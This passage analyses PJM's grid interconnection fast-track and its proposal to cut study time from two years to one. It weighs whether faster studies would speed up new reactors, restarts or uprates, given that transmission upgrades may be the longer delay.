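PJM now has a fast-track review for up to ten projects a year over two years, open to projects of at least 250 megawatts that can start operating within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Hardly any new reactor could meet that deadline. A restart might, but Crane's owner has already arranged to transfer grid rights from another plant.

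Under its November proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large customers together, reducing the expected interconnection process time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Developers would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build, which should remove speculative projects. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the plan would slow connections. Miller works for an association of corporate electricity buyers, whose members have a direct interest in the rules. Neither Miller's prediction nor PJM's one-year estimate has been tested.

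A two-year study for a new large reactor can run alongside licensing and construction, so shortening it by a year may not bring power any sooner. Grid upgrades are more likely to cause a delay, because a major new transmission line can take as long to approve and build as the reactor. Faster studies would help most with uprates, which owners can sometimes finish within a few years.
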